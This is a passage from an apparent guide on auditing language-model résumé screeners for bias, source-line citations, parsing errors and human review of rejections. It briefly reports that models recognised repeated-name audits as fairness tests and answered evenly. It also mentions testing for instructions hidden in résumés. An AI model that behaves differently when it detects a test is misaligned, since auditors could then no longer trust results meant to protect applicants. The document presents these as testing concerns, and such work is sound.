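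Criterion labels keep the findings separate so that the employer can apply its own rule to them, but their accuracy depends on how well the model reads. All four models reliably noticed added preferred qualifications. When the researchers removed three requirements, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the gaps and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

The choice between these models would matter more to the hospital than the choice of format. Suppose 90 of its 400 applicants meet all three required criteria and the other 310 each lack exactly one. If the same detection rates held and the system labelled every qualified applicant correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would let through about 40 ineligible applicants, for a queue of 130. MiniMax-M3 would let through about 229, for a queue of 319, so the recruiters would gain little from using it.

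### The order of the résumés

When the four models compared two résumés, all of them picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it 58% more often in second place and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often, and both picked it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

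Other researchers have found the opposite preference. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine smaller open-weight models, which overwhelmingly picked the first résumé when they had to choose. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five newer models rank candidates in groups of four, and the one listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average. The findings don't contradict each other, because the models and prompts differed, but they do mean an employer can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment. It can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, or have the model assess each résumé separately.

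### Race and gender

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. These models convert text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers put names associated with Black or white men and women on 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and counted whose résumés were among the most similar 10%.

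*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a later summary for the Brookings Institution, reports that white-associated names did better in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Résumés with Black men's names never did better than those with white men's names.

The 85.1% is a share of tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, and does not measure how much a name lowered any applicant's chances. It also doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 27 tests that the summary describes, so it is unclear what the researchers counted. Because they chose names to reflect the American population, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text. They found that a name's frequency affected selection, so some of the gap may come from frequency. They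 also did not ask the models whether an applicant met a criterion. The result is a good reason to distrust similarity matching, which some products still use, but it is weak evidence about a current model that labels criteria.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger audit of 14 models in June. They showed each model about 6,000 real job postings, with four pairs of candidate profiles per posting, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviewing candidates with white-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-associated names. Seven of the 13 later models favoured Black-associated names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more also favoured them, but the gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for the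 number of models tested, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that developers overcorrected when training bias out of their models. Their evidence for a reversal is limited because the older generation consists of a single model, which said yes to 91% of the profiles. A separate study supports the direction of bias they found in newer models. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models picked white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. A preference for Black or female applicants is no more acceptable in a screener than the reverse, and an employer that tests only for bias against these groups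 could miss it.

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested the five newest models in any of these audits, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and emergency treatment. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points against Black-associated names, with a plausible range from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 in their favour. These results are encouraging for the models tested, but they come from only 12 base profiles in each field.

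Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black-associated names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged its results with those of four other models, and a gap of that size in one of the five would move the average by only about 0.2 points. An average over several models therefore can't show that the one an employer uses is unbiased.

### How a test can create a disparity

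The instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Chen and Xiao paired résumés for jobs in Sydney and ran each comparison under different instructions. When they forbade ties, the models seemed to select candidates from other backgrounds only 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so this looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

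When a model must choose between two equally qualified candidates, even a slight tendency can decide the result. Suppose it would score one résumé at 80.1 and an otherwise identical one at 80.0. Both would clear a pass mark of 70, but in a forced choice the first could win every time, and a difference of a tenth of a point would look like total exclusion of the second.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, which is right if the aim is to learn whether a model rates one group as less qualified. That is less reassuring for an employer whose software forces a choice. If the hospital has one interview place left and ten applicants with the same labels, a system that must choose one will follow whatever tendency it has. The others will be rejected, just as they would be if the model had rated them unqualified. The hospital can avoid this by allowing ties and breaking them with its own written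 rule.

The audits can disagree and all be right because they tested different things. Wilson and Caliskan measured text similarity in older models and counted how often one group did better. Gao and colleagues measured yes-or-no decisions by models of several generations, with enough pairs to detect gaps of less than one percentage point. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over the newest models and allowed ties, and Chen and Xiao changed only the permitted answers. Each result applies to the model, prompt and output format that produced it, so no single verdict on whether AI screening is biased could cover them all.

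Averages can also hide large differences between individuals. Roy and colleagues put Indian surnames on résumés, half of them associated with legally protected castes and tribes, and found no significant difference between the groups. But after they removed two requirements from an engineer's résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In other cases the applicant with the surname from a protected group scored higher, so the differences largely cancelled out. A parallel test with American first names found 29 significant differences between groups for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none for the other three models.

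### Why removing names is not enough

Removing names is easy and eliminates one cue, but it doesn't make an application anonymous. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, most with a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested could nearly always identify the candidate's ethnicity and gender, scoring at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender, where 1 is perfect. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender showed mainly in activities and hobbies. Human volunteers did about as well, so recruiters may also be able to infer both from a nameless résumé.

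An employer could delete the languages too. Chen and Xiao tested this by giving all 620 of their résumés the same language line. Models still identified the candidate's background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the text contained explicit clues, but with the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

Deleting every clue to an applicant's identity would also delete qualifications. An applicant to the hospital might write that she "ran the monthly wages for the twelve staff of a Hindu temple", which is evidence for a required criterion and also suggests her religion. Deleting the whole line would remove that evidence, and deleting only the temple would leave a recruiter unable to check the employer. Wilson and Caliskan make the more general point that such details are often inseparable from the achievements that matter.

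It is less clear how often these clues change the outcome. Tan and colleagues compared 18 models and found that résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, while those with markers of Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Some of the markers could have looked relevant to the job, as a robotics club might for an engineering role. But in a smaller test of four models, the résumés differed only in the stated language, and all four models selected the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps.

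Chen and Xiao found almost no such effect. In their scoring test, any shared effect of background was below 0.13 points out of 100. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because one of the measures Tan and colleagues used was how often each group's résumés reached the highest score for a job. A résumé one point below the top score doesn't count at all on that measure. The studies also used different countries, models and markers. When an employer has many near-equal applicants and few places, the top-score measure is closer to what happens at the cut-off.

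### The form of output that the evidence favours

The evidence favours having the model label each résumé against each criterion, with only one résumé per prompt to avoid the order problem. Labels let the employer apply its own ranking of the criteria instead of the model's hidden weights. An "unclear" label lets the model abstain on a single criterion, so a person can settle that criterion without reassessing the whole résumé. Ordinary program code should combine the labels, as in the United Nations University prototype.

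Labels are useful because a person can check one against the résumé in seconds, which isn't possible with a score such as 72. But they are not the most sensitive form of output, and they can fail badly, as MiniMax-M3's 26% shows. None of these audits measured whether names change criterion labels, only whether they change scores, ratings, rankings or yes-or-no decisions.

A 0–100 score is useful in testing because it can show that a name or a hobby is affecting the model before any label changes. Employers shouldn't use the score to set a pass mark, but any that insist on one have to set it separately for each model and role family. Forced choices and rankings without ties are the worst option when candidates are nearly equal.

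### A test on the employer's own role families

Published audits can't stand in for a local test, since results vary with the model, the prompt and the job. The hospital should test the exact configured system that it plans to use, with the payroll family's written criteria and combining rule. The test needs at least the following:

1. Base résumés that exactly meet the required criteria, in several styles and layouts, including some that imitate real past applications.
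2. Versions that lack one required criterion each. Versions that lack all three are too easy, and a system can look excellent on them while missing the differences that decide interviews.
3. Versions in which the evidence is doubtful and the right label is "unclear".
4. Plainly unqualified applicants, to see whether any change of name or wording gets them through.
5. Versions that differ only in the name, the wording, the layout, the position in the batch, or details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering.

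People who know payroll work should confirm the right label for each version before the test, without seeing the software's output or which words were changed. If a fifth of them disagree, as the experts did in the study by Roy and colleagues, the criterion probably needs rewriting. The fourth item comes from *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They point out that a test using only qualified candidates can show who loses a deserved place but not who gains an undeserved one. They also suggest using one model to write the test résumés and another to judge them, in case a model favours its own style. Castleman and colleagues found no consistent sign of such favouritism, but the precaution takes little extra work.

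The fifth item is easy to get wrong because a current model will probably recognise the test if the hospital submits the same résumé four times under four names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models rated the résumés in every such set equally and, when asked directly what the request was for, called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. Models also gave equal ratings when the résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so equal ratings in such a test don't show how models would treat those names in ordinary use. The hospital should scatter the versions among applications of varying quality and make sure that every group of names appears on the same applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, an apparent gap of 0.32 points between Black and white names shrank to 0.01 once they compared the same applications.

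When the hospital tests for bias, it should compare résumés carrying different names with each other as well as with a nameless copy. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model marked down an underqualified candidate's résumé whenever it carried a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white applicant. Comparing only the Black-associated names with the nameless version would have made this look like racial bias.

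A test that finds no problem is informative only if it could have detected one. One way to check is to plant a known disparity, such as by lowering one group's results by a fixed amount, and see whether the analysis detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings, they reliably detected planted gaps of 0.25 or more but not those of 0.10 or less. The test also needs enough trials. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is about 10% after 30 trials and 3% after 100. Running one résumé 100 times doesn't count as 100 independent trials, but it does show whether the résumé gets the same label each time.

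The hospital should decide in advance what counts as a pass, and use more than one measure. In an example that Yashwant and colleagues ran on 100 artificial candidates, score changes and places on the shortlist stayed within tolerance, but measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral baseline, which had no added demographic signal. That suggests ordinary instability rather than bias, but an unstable ranking is still a problem for applicants. The test should also cover instructions hidden in résumés and unauthorised requests from staff, which Roy and colleagues examined in their second study. The test can't replace later checks on selection rates in live use, because invented résumés never match the real pool.

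These tests all measure whether the output agrees with the criteria, and the criteria may be wrong, so even a perfect result would not show that the system picks people who do the job well. Roy and colleagues say their experiments don't establish whether the assessments predict success in employment. To find out, the hospital would have to compare its labels with the later performance of the clerks it hired, but it still wouldn't know how the applicants it turned away would have done.

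## Linking each extracted claim to its line in the résumé

The third control displays the source line for each criterion label, because a recruiter can check a label in seconds only if the evidence is on the screen.

### How the link works

A screener can produce source lines in five steps:

1. The system stores the applicant's original file unchanged.
2. It converts a copy to text, numbers every line, and records where each line sits on the page.
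3. The model returns each claim with a quotation and the numbers of the lines it came from.
4. Ordinary program code checks that the quotation occurs in those lines.
5. The recruiter sees the claim and the passage side by side.

An even safer design has code copy the displayed words from the applicant's text, so the model never writes them. The programmer Simon Willison credits this pattern to Matt Yeung, who named it Deterministic Quoting. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a résumé parser at Alibaba that works this way. For a long job description, the model returns only a range of line numbers, such as 15 to 25, and code copies out those lines. When the model wrote out the descriptions itself, accuracy on long passages fell from 86% to 78% on a set of synthetic Chinese résumés.

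The Alibaba parser also discards any job whose employer and title the code can't find in the original text. That removes invented jobs, but it might also remove a real one if the applicant wrote "St Mary's" and the model expanded it to "St Mary's Hospital". An applicant could lose years of experience this way without anyone knowing. When a check fails, the hospital should keep the claim, mark it "unclear" and send it to a recruiter.

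General-purpose tools offer parts of the same mechanism. *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) presents a free Google library that records the character position of each extracted item and highlights the item in the source. The library can also add facts that the model infers from its general knowledge. If an applicant mentions Sage, for example, the model could add that Sage sells payroll software. That fact is useful, but it isn't on the résumé, so the screener has to mark it as an inference.

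Anthropic offers developers a citation feature for its Claude models. According to *Citations*, the software splits a document into sentences, the model points to one or more of them, and the software extracts their text. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid. For plain text, the pointer is a range of characters, but for a PDF it is only a page number. A developer can link to single lines by supplying the résumé as separate blocks, one per line.

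Developers can't use Claude's citations feature with Structured Outputs, the setting that forces Claude's answer into a fixed format. A screener needs its labels in a fixed format, so the developer has to either build the links separately or make one request for the citations and another for the labels.

### What a source line can get wrong

A pointer can be valid but useless as evidence. A good source line needs the four properties in this table, and code can fully verify only the first.

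| Property | How it could fail for a payroll applicant | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The quotation exists | The screener quotes "managed payroll in Sage", which the applicant never wrote | Program code |
| It supports the claim | The claim is "two years of payroll work", but the passage is "supported the payroll team during a change of software" | A person who knows the criterion |
| It is complete in context | The screener quotes "a payroll qualification" from "working towards a payroll qualification" | A person who can see the surrounding text |
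| It influenced the output | The model guessed from an employer's name, then found a line that fitted | Tests that change the passage |

When a résumé screener checks a quotation against the résumé, it can ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, but it shouldn't ignore a changed word. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, found that models often produce quotations that differ from the source by a few words. They looked for the most similar passage in the document and accepted it if the two shared at least 70% of their distinct words. By that rule, a model's "calculated deductions for 300 staff each month" matches the applicant's "calculated deductions for 30 staff each month", because they share six of eight distinct words. This does little harm if the recruiter sees the applicant's version, but displaying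 the model's would be a serious error.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test on legal citations, suggests that employers can't rely on a second model to check these links. It looked at hard cases in which GPT-5 had wrongly accepted a citation to the wrong page. Where the legal text included a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time, and a text search would have caught all of these errors. About two-thirds of wrongly accepted citations also came with a model explanation that the page expressly or directly supported the point, which would reassure anyone reading it.

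### Support, context and influence

Quotations that pass the code's check for verbatim wording often fail to support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured this for clinical claims generated by three small OpenAI models, counting only claims with at least one quotation that had passed a verbatim check. Another model judged whether the quotations supported the claims.

| Model | Supported, strict standard | Supported, lenient standard | Strict, claims under 25 words | Strict, claims of 35 words or more |
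| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 87% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 100% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 99% | 77% | 51% |

The gap between the two standards suggests that most of the failures were quotations that supported only part of a claim. Two of the three models did much worse on long claims, so a screener should make short claims with one fact in each. "Ran payroll for 300 staff using Sage from 2021 to 2024" contains at least four facts, and a line that proves only three of them can still look convincing. The newer GPT-5.4-mini also did worse than GPT-5-mini, so an employer can't assume that a newer model will choose better source lines.

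Models also have trouble finding the right passage. When Yeginbergen and colleagues asked the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B to cite evidence for biomedical answers, it scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right passages. A résumé screener has few documents to choose from, so nearly all of its difficulty lies in quoting the right passage. Larger models would probably do better, and a résumé is much easier to search than a set of medical abstracts. In the same biomedical test, 82% of citations pointed to the first two of five documents. If the hospital puts a cover letter and certificates after the résumé, it should test whether the model ever cites them.

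The recruiter needs to see the quoted words in context, ideally within the whole job entry, including its heading and dates, because "calculated tax deductions" means less under "two-week placement" than under "payroll officer". However, in a study with eight participants, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that people struggled with long source passages, and one said that highlighting sentences within them helped a lot. Showing the full entry with the quoted words highlighted seems a sensible compromise, although eight people are too few to settle a design.

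Influence is the hardest property to establish. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A model can meet the first two conditions but fail the third if it answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

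A model may cite a document because it contains matching words, even if it doesn't support the claim. One study tested for this error with Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. The study took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents without any supporting facts, and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before. The test was designed to provoke the error in one older model, so 57% isn't the rate in ordinary use. But the same mechanism is plausible in other models. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B and found that its decisions to cite relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. A screener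 that relied on such cues might attach any line containing the word "payroll" to any claim about payroll.

For a single applicant, whether the cited line supports the label matters more than whether it influenced the model. If the line proves that she calculated deductions, the label is right, however the model arrived at it. Influence matters more when someone investigates a pattern of decisions, because the cited lines could all look like good evidence while the labels depended on something else, such as a name. The hospital can test for this by deleting the cited line and running the application again. If the label stays at "present" and the model cites no other good evidence, the line probably wasn't the reason for the label.

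### Citations added afterwards

Some systems write the answer first and add citations in a separate pass. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this with citing while writing the answer, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B on general questions, scientific text and fact-checking. Human raters found fabricated or out-of-set citations in 37% of answers cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during writing. They judged that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing.

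The researchers' recommendation for high-stakes work, to add citations after the answer is written, transfers poorly to résumés. Code can already block fabricated quotations, which removes much of the advantage of citing afterwards, and Wallat and colleagues point out that a citation found afterwards can't reflect how the model reached its answer. On the fact-checking task, citing during the answer was also more accurate (94% against 75%), though it covered far less of the relevant evidence (27% against 74%).

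It is better for a screener to select the passages first and then label each criterion from those passages alone. The labelling step never receives the rest of the résumé, so an unrelated hobby or the applicant's name can't affect the labels unless it appears in a selected passage. However, any evidence the selection step misses is also unavailable for labelling, so it becomes more important to show what the system left out.

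### Experience computed from dates

Some claims have no single line to quote. Suppose an applicant lists one payroll job as "2019–2021" and another as "2021–2023". A model that counts calendar years finds three in each job and reports six years of experience. But 2021 appears twice, and the two jobs span only five calendar years:

$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B| = 3 + 3 - 1 = 5$$

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of calendar years in the two jobs. Even five years is a maximum. If the applicant started each job on the last day of the first year shown and left on the first day of the last, she has barely more than two years of experience. She probably meets the hospital's two-year requirement, but the résumé doesn't show by how much she exceeds it. The hospital might rank applicants by that amount.

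A quotation check can't catch this error, since neither "six years" nor "five years" appears in the résumé. The link has to show both date lines and the calculation, with a range if the months are missing, such as "2019–2021 and 2021–2023; between 2 and 5 years". The model should extract the dates and code should do the arithmetic, as it does for scores in the UNU Campus Computing Centre prototype. The prototype also tracks where the model's own score differs from the computed one, and the hospital could do the same for years of experience.

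Dates are among the easiest things to extract. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on real résumés, most of the larger models got at least 96% of date fields right. Citing is harder when a claim depends on reasoning from several pieces of evidence. *Citation Failure* (2025) examined this difficulty across 18 models. A person should therefore check that a calculation of experience includes every relevant job and no others, because code can add the dates correctly and still count a year of bar work as payroll experience.

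### Claims of absence

The claim most likely to get an applicant rejected is that a qualification is missing, and that claim has no résumé line to link to. A recruiter can catch a falsely reported qualification by reading the line quoted for it, but she has to read the whole application to find one the software missed, which is the work it was meant to save her.

The hospital's written criteria already reduce the problem by treating silence about payroll software as "unclear". An "absent" label for that criterion should come with a line showing that the applicant did payroll on paper. But "no job that could have included payroll" is a statement about the entire résumé. For such a finding, the screen should show:

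- the wording of the criterion;
- the pages and lines that the software read, and any that it could not;
- the nearest match, with the reason it fell short;
- the lines of the résumé that the system did not use for any claim.

For example, the recruiter might see: "No payroll work found. Read 1 of 2 pages. Nearest match, line 22: 'kept staff timesheets'." The missing page matters more than the label, because it might list payroll work. If the software had read both pages, she could use the nearest match to decide whether keeping timesheets in that job could have included payroll.

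The idea of listing unused lines comes from *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface for questions about research papers. The interface marks unsupported claims in the answer and shows claims from the papers that the answer omitted. If the system did not use 20 lines of a 60-line résumé, a recruiter can skim those 20 much faster than she can reread the whole résumé.

Participants in the study for *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* often resorted to keyword searches when the tool gave them no source passage or an insufficient one. A recruiter who searches for "payroll software" won't find "Sage", so her search would seem to confirm the screener's false "absent".

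An "absent" label with nothing beside it fails the third control. The display also can't correct the opposite error, where the model marks a missing requirement as "present", but the recruiter can at least reject the quotation shown with that label.

### Résumés that the software misreads

The check in step four compares the quotation with the converted text, not with the page that the applicant designed. If the conversion goes wrong, a false quotation can pass. Suppose a résumé has a narrow left column with "Volunteering" above "2016–2023", and a main column with "Payroll assistant" above "March to June 2022". Software that reads straight across the page produces this:

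> Volunteering Payroll assistant
> 2016–2023 March to June 2022

The text now contains the words "Payroll assistant 2016–2023" in that order, so a four-month job appears to have lasted seven years. The code still finds the quotation at the exact location the model gave.

About 20% of the résumés that Zhu and colleagues analysed had multiple columns or similar layouts. At that rate, roughly 80 of the hospital's 400 résumés would have them. Their parser uses a vision model to divide the page into blocks before it orders the text. Without that step, accuracy on long passages in the synthetic résumés fell from 86% to 76%. It fell to 74% when the parser relied only on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of words into text, and ignored the text already stored in the PDF. Accuracy on names and dates fell much less, so a garbled résumé may still produce a tidy list of employers.

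The gap was wider on real résumés. On long passages, Claude 4 scored 0.55 out of 1 working directly from OCR text and 0.85 within the full Alibaba system. The two setups differed in several ways, including their prompts, and the test set had only 100 real résumés. Still, the comparison shows how much the surrounding software can matter when the model stays the same.

*ParseBench* (2026) illustrates the failure on a three-column page of an American government journal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting the words right but 0.23 for their order. Another product treated the columns as a table and read across them. This is only one page, and not from a résumé, but it shows why counting correctly read words is a poor way to test a résumé parser.

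The system can solve this by showing the recruiter an image of the relevant part of the original page, with the passage outlined. To do so, it has to record where each line sits. In the example, she would see at once that "2016–2023" belongs to the other column. Invisible text would show up as an outline around a blank space.

Scanned résumés need a separate check. Anthropic warns that its feature can't cite a scanned PDF without extractable text, and other tools may return a few stray characters. Code can count the characters on each page and send any nearly empty page to a person before the model labels anything. Otherwise the system could mark every criterion "absent" just because the résumé was scanned.

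### What the applicant wrote and what is true

Even an accurate source line proves only that the résumé contains a statement, not that the statement is true. An applicant who invents five years of payroll work gets a quotation and a "present" label, and will probably do better than an honest applicant who describes her work vaguely. The hospital could make this harder to forget by wording the claim as "applicant states five years of payroll work".

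The UNU Campus Computing Centre prototype goes somewhat further by comparing the résumé with the applicant's answers to a written questionnaire. It treats a detailed answer that agrees with the résumé as the strongest evidence, and a vague or contradictory answer as a possible sign of exaggeration. The questionnaire can also reveal skills missing from the résumé. But the applicant supplies both documents and may have had a language model write them, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a certificate, a reference or a short payroll exercise at the interview.

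### Whether source lines make recruiters check less

Source lines might backfire if recruiters treat a quotation as proof and stop reading. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested a similar risk with 303 people in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five, either to relevant web pages or to pages chosen at random from other people's questions.

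Citations raised participants' trust in the answers, but five citations raised it no more than one did. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and moving the mouse over a citation number to see a web address counted as checking. When they did check random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people also rarely clicked on source links.

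So the objection is sound for links. With five criteria and 400 applicants, the hospital's screener would produce 2,000 labels, and recruiters who checked as rarely as those participants would look at the evidence for about 195. But the participants weren't making a decision and weren't responsible for wrong answers. The experiment also measured how much they said they trusted the chatbot, which isn't the same as acting on its errors. Ding and colleagues say earlier findings on whether explanations raise trust are mixed.

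The control requires the résumé passage to be visible beside the claim, so that a recruiter can compare the two without clicking. This makes checking easier, but these experiments did not involve résumé screening, and recruiters can still easily skip a visible passage after hundreds of applications. An icon that opens the résumé at the right page would not meet this requirement, because it recreates the conditions in which people checked one answer in ten.

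## What counts as a rejection and the case for leaving it to people

A source line can help an applicant only if someone opens the application, so the second control requires an identified person to open and decide on every application before the employer rejects the candidate. How much work this takes depends on what counts as a rejection.

### Rejection by effect

Any act or omission that ends a candidate's chance counts as a rejection, so the easiest way to find rejections is to work backwards. Once the hospital has filled its 40 interview places, it can list everyone who didn't get one and check who opened each application and decided against it. If nobody did, the hospital has broken the rule, however its software labels the outcome.

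| Case | How the applicant loses | Does the control allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic refusal email | The model labels a required criterion "absent" and the software sends a refusal | No |
| Score threshold | The software archives everyone who scores below 70 | No, unless a person opens and decides on the archived applications |
| Ranking with an unopened lower part | Recruiters read from the top and stop when the places are full | No |
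| Bulk "reject all" click | A recruiter selects 360 names and clicks once | No, unless she has already opened and decided on each one |
| Vacancy closed with applications unread | The hospital fills the job and closes the file | No, but people may differ if the hospital cancels the job |
| Fixed rule | The form refuses anyone without a licence that the law requires | Not as worded, but people reasonably differ |

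The refusal email is a problem only because no person decided to reject the applicant. Software can send all 360 letters once the recruiters have decided. Holding an automatic refusal until nine the next morning makes it look more human, but a person still hasn't made the decision.

A bulk rejection made with one click is the easiest kind to mistake for a human decision, because the software logs the recruiter's name, the date and the time. But if she opened none of the applications, she only approved the software's list. An investigator might suspect this from 360 rejections logged in the same second, although the log would look the same if she had read every application first and rejected the applicants together at the end. The system therefore has to record when she opened each application and what she decided.

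A closed vacancy is harder to classify. If the hospital finds a clerk among the first 150 applications and never opens the other 250, it has rejected those 250 people unread. If it loses the funding and hires nobody, it hasn't preferred one applicant to another. It seems reasonable to say it withdrew the job rather than rejected the applicants, as long as it doesn't advertise the same post a month later and invite only the people its screener had ranked highest.

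### Fixed rules

Suppose the hospital is also hiring nurses, and the law requires nurses to hold a current registration. The hospital's application form asks whether the applicant is registered and refuses everyone who answers no.

There is a good case for allowing this. The rule needs no AI model and treats every applicant alike, and applicants get an answer at once instead of after a month. A recruiter who has to confirm 60 such refusals may also get used to clicking without reading and carry the habit over to harder cases.

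However, an applicant's situation may be more complicated than the rule. A student might expect her registration in June for a job that starts in July, a nurse from abroad might be halfway through transferring hers, and someone else might have ticked the wrong box. An error in the rule itself affects everyone it is applied to. In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had noticed the problem after reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing.

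A narrow exception seems defensible if it meets four conditions:

- the law imposes the requirement, and not the employer's preference;
- the applicant answers a direct question, so no model infers the answer from a résumé;
- the form explains the consequence and lets the applicant correct the answer before submitting it;
- the refusal names a person who will look at the application on request.

An employer that uses this exception doesn't meet the control as worded and should say so in its records. The hospital gains little from it, since 60 applications at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. None of the criteria for the payroll clerk job would qualify, because no law requires two years of payroll work.

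### Why choosing 40 means rejecting 360

When only 40 of 400 applicants can advance, choosing the 40 also rejects the other 360. If the recruiters invite the 40 that the software picked and open no other applications, the software has rejected the rest, even if the vendor calls its list a recommendation or the hospital says it only wanted to find the strongest candidates first. It would be different if the hospital interviewed everyone who met the required criteria, because advancing one applicant would then not exclude another.

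Automating only some of the choices causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the software automatically invites the 25 applicants with the best labels, and recruiters read the remaining 375 applications to fill 15 places. A person now makes every rejection, so the hospital meets the control. But the average chance for those 375 applicants has dropped from one in ten to one in 25, and nobody has compared them with the 25 already invited. If the software invited one of the 25 because it misread a date, the applicant who would otherwise have had that place can no longer get it. The hospital should treat automatic selections as provisional until its recruiters have opened all 400 applications.

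The software can still save time when a recruiter opens every application. If labels and source lines let the recruiter decide on each of the 360 weaker applications in two minutes instead of five, those take 12 hours. The other 40, at five minutes each, take a little over three. The hospital still saves more than half of the original 33 hours, provided two minutes is enough for a real decision.

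An employer with 10,000 applicants for one post would need more than 300 hours to read their applications, even at two minutes each. It can limit the number before screening starts, for instance by announcing that the vacancy will close after 400 applications. This is unfair to people who hear about the job late or need longer to apply. But they know the vacancy has closed, and the employer doesn't accept thousands of applications it has no intention of reading.

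### Checking a sample

A manager might suggest reading only a random sample of the 360. Suppose a recruiter reads 60 and finds that none of them belonged among the 40. The true error rate *p* could still be as high as the value at which 60 clean results in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.049$$

That is about 5%, or 18 of the 360. (The exact limit is 16, because the recruiter has already cleared 60 people in a small pool.)

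When the number of interviews is fixed, each applicant wrongly left out means another was wrongly included. If 5% of the 360 applicants left out were errors, 18 of the 40 interviews, or 45%, would go to applicants who should have ranked lower. The hospital might never notice, because all 40 could be competent payroll clerks.

A larger sample helps less than one might expect. To rule out two or more errors with the same confidence, the recruiter would have to read 280 applications without finding an error. To rule out even one, she would have to read 342, and reading the remaining 18 would add little work.

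If she instead finds three errors among the 60, the best estimate for the whole group is again 18. She can correct those three, but about 15 more are probably among the 300 applications she hasn't read, and she doesn't know which. Sampling also doesn't satisfy the control, because no person has decided on those 300. It works better as a second check, in which another recruiter rereads a random sample of applications that the first has already declined.

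### The argument for a person

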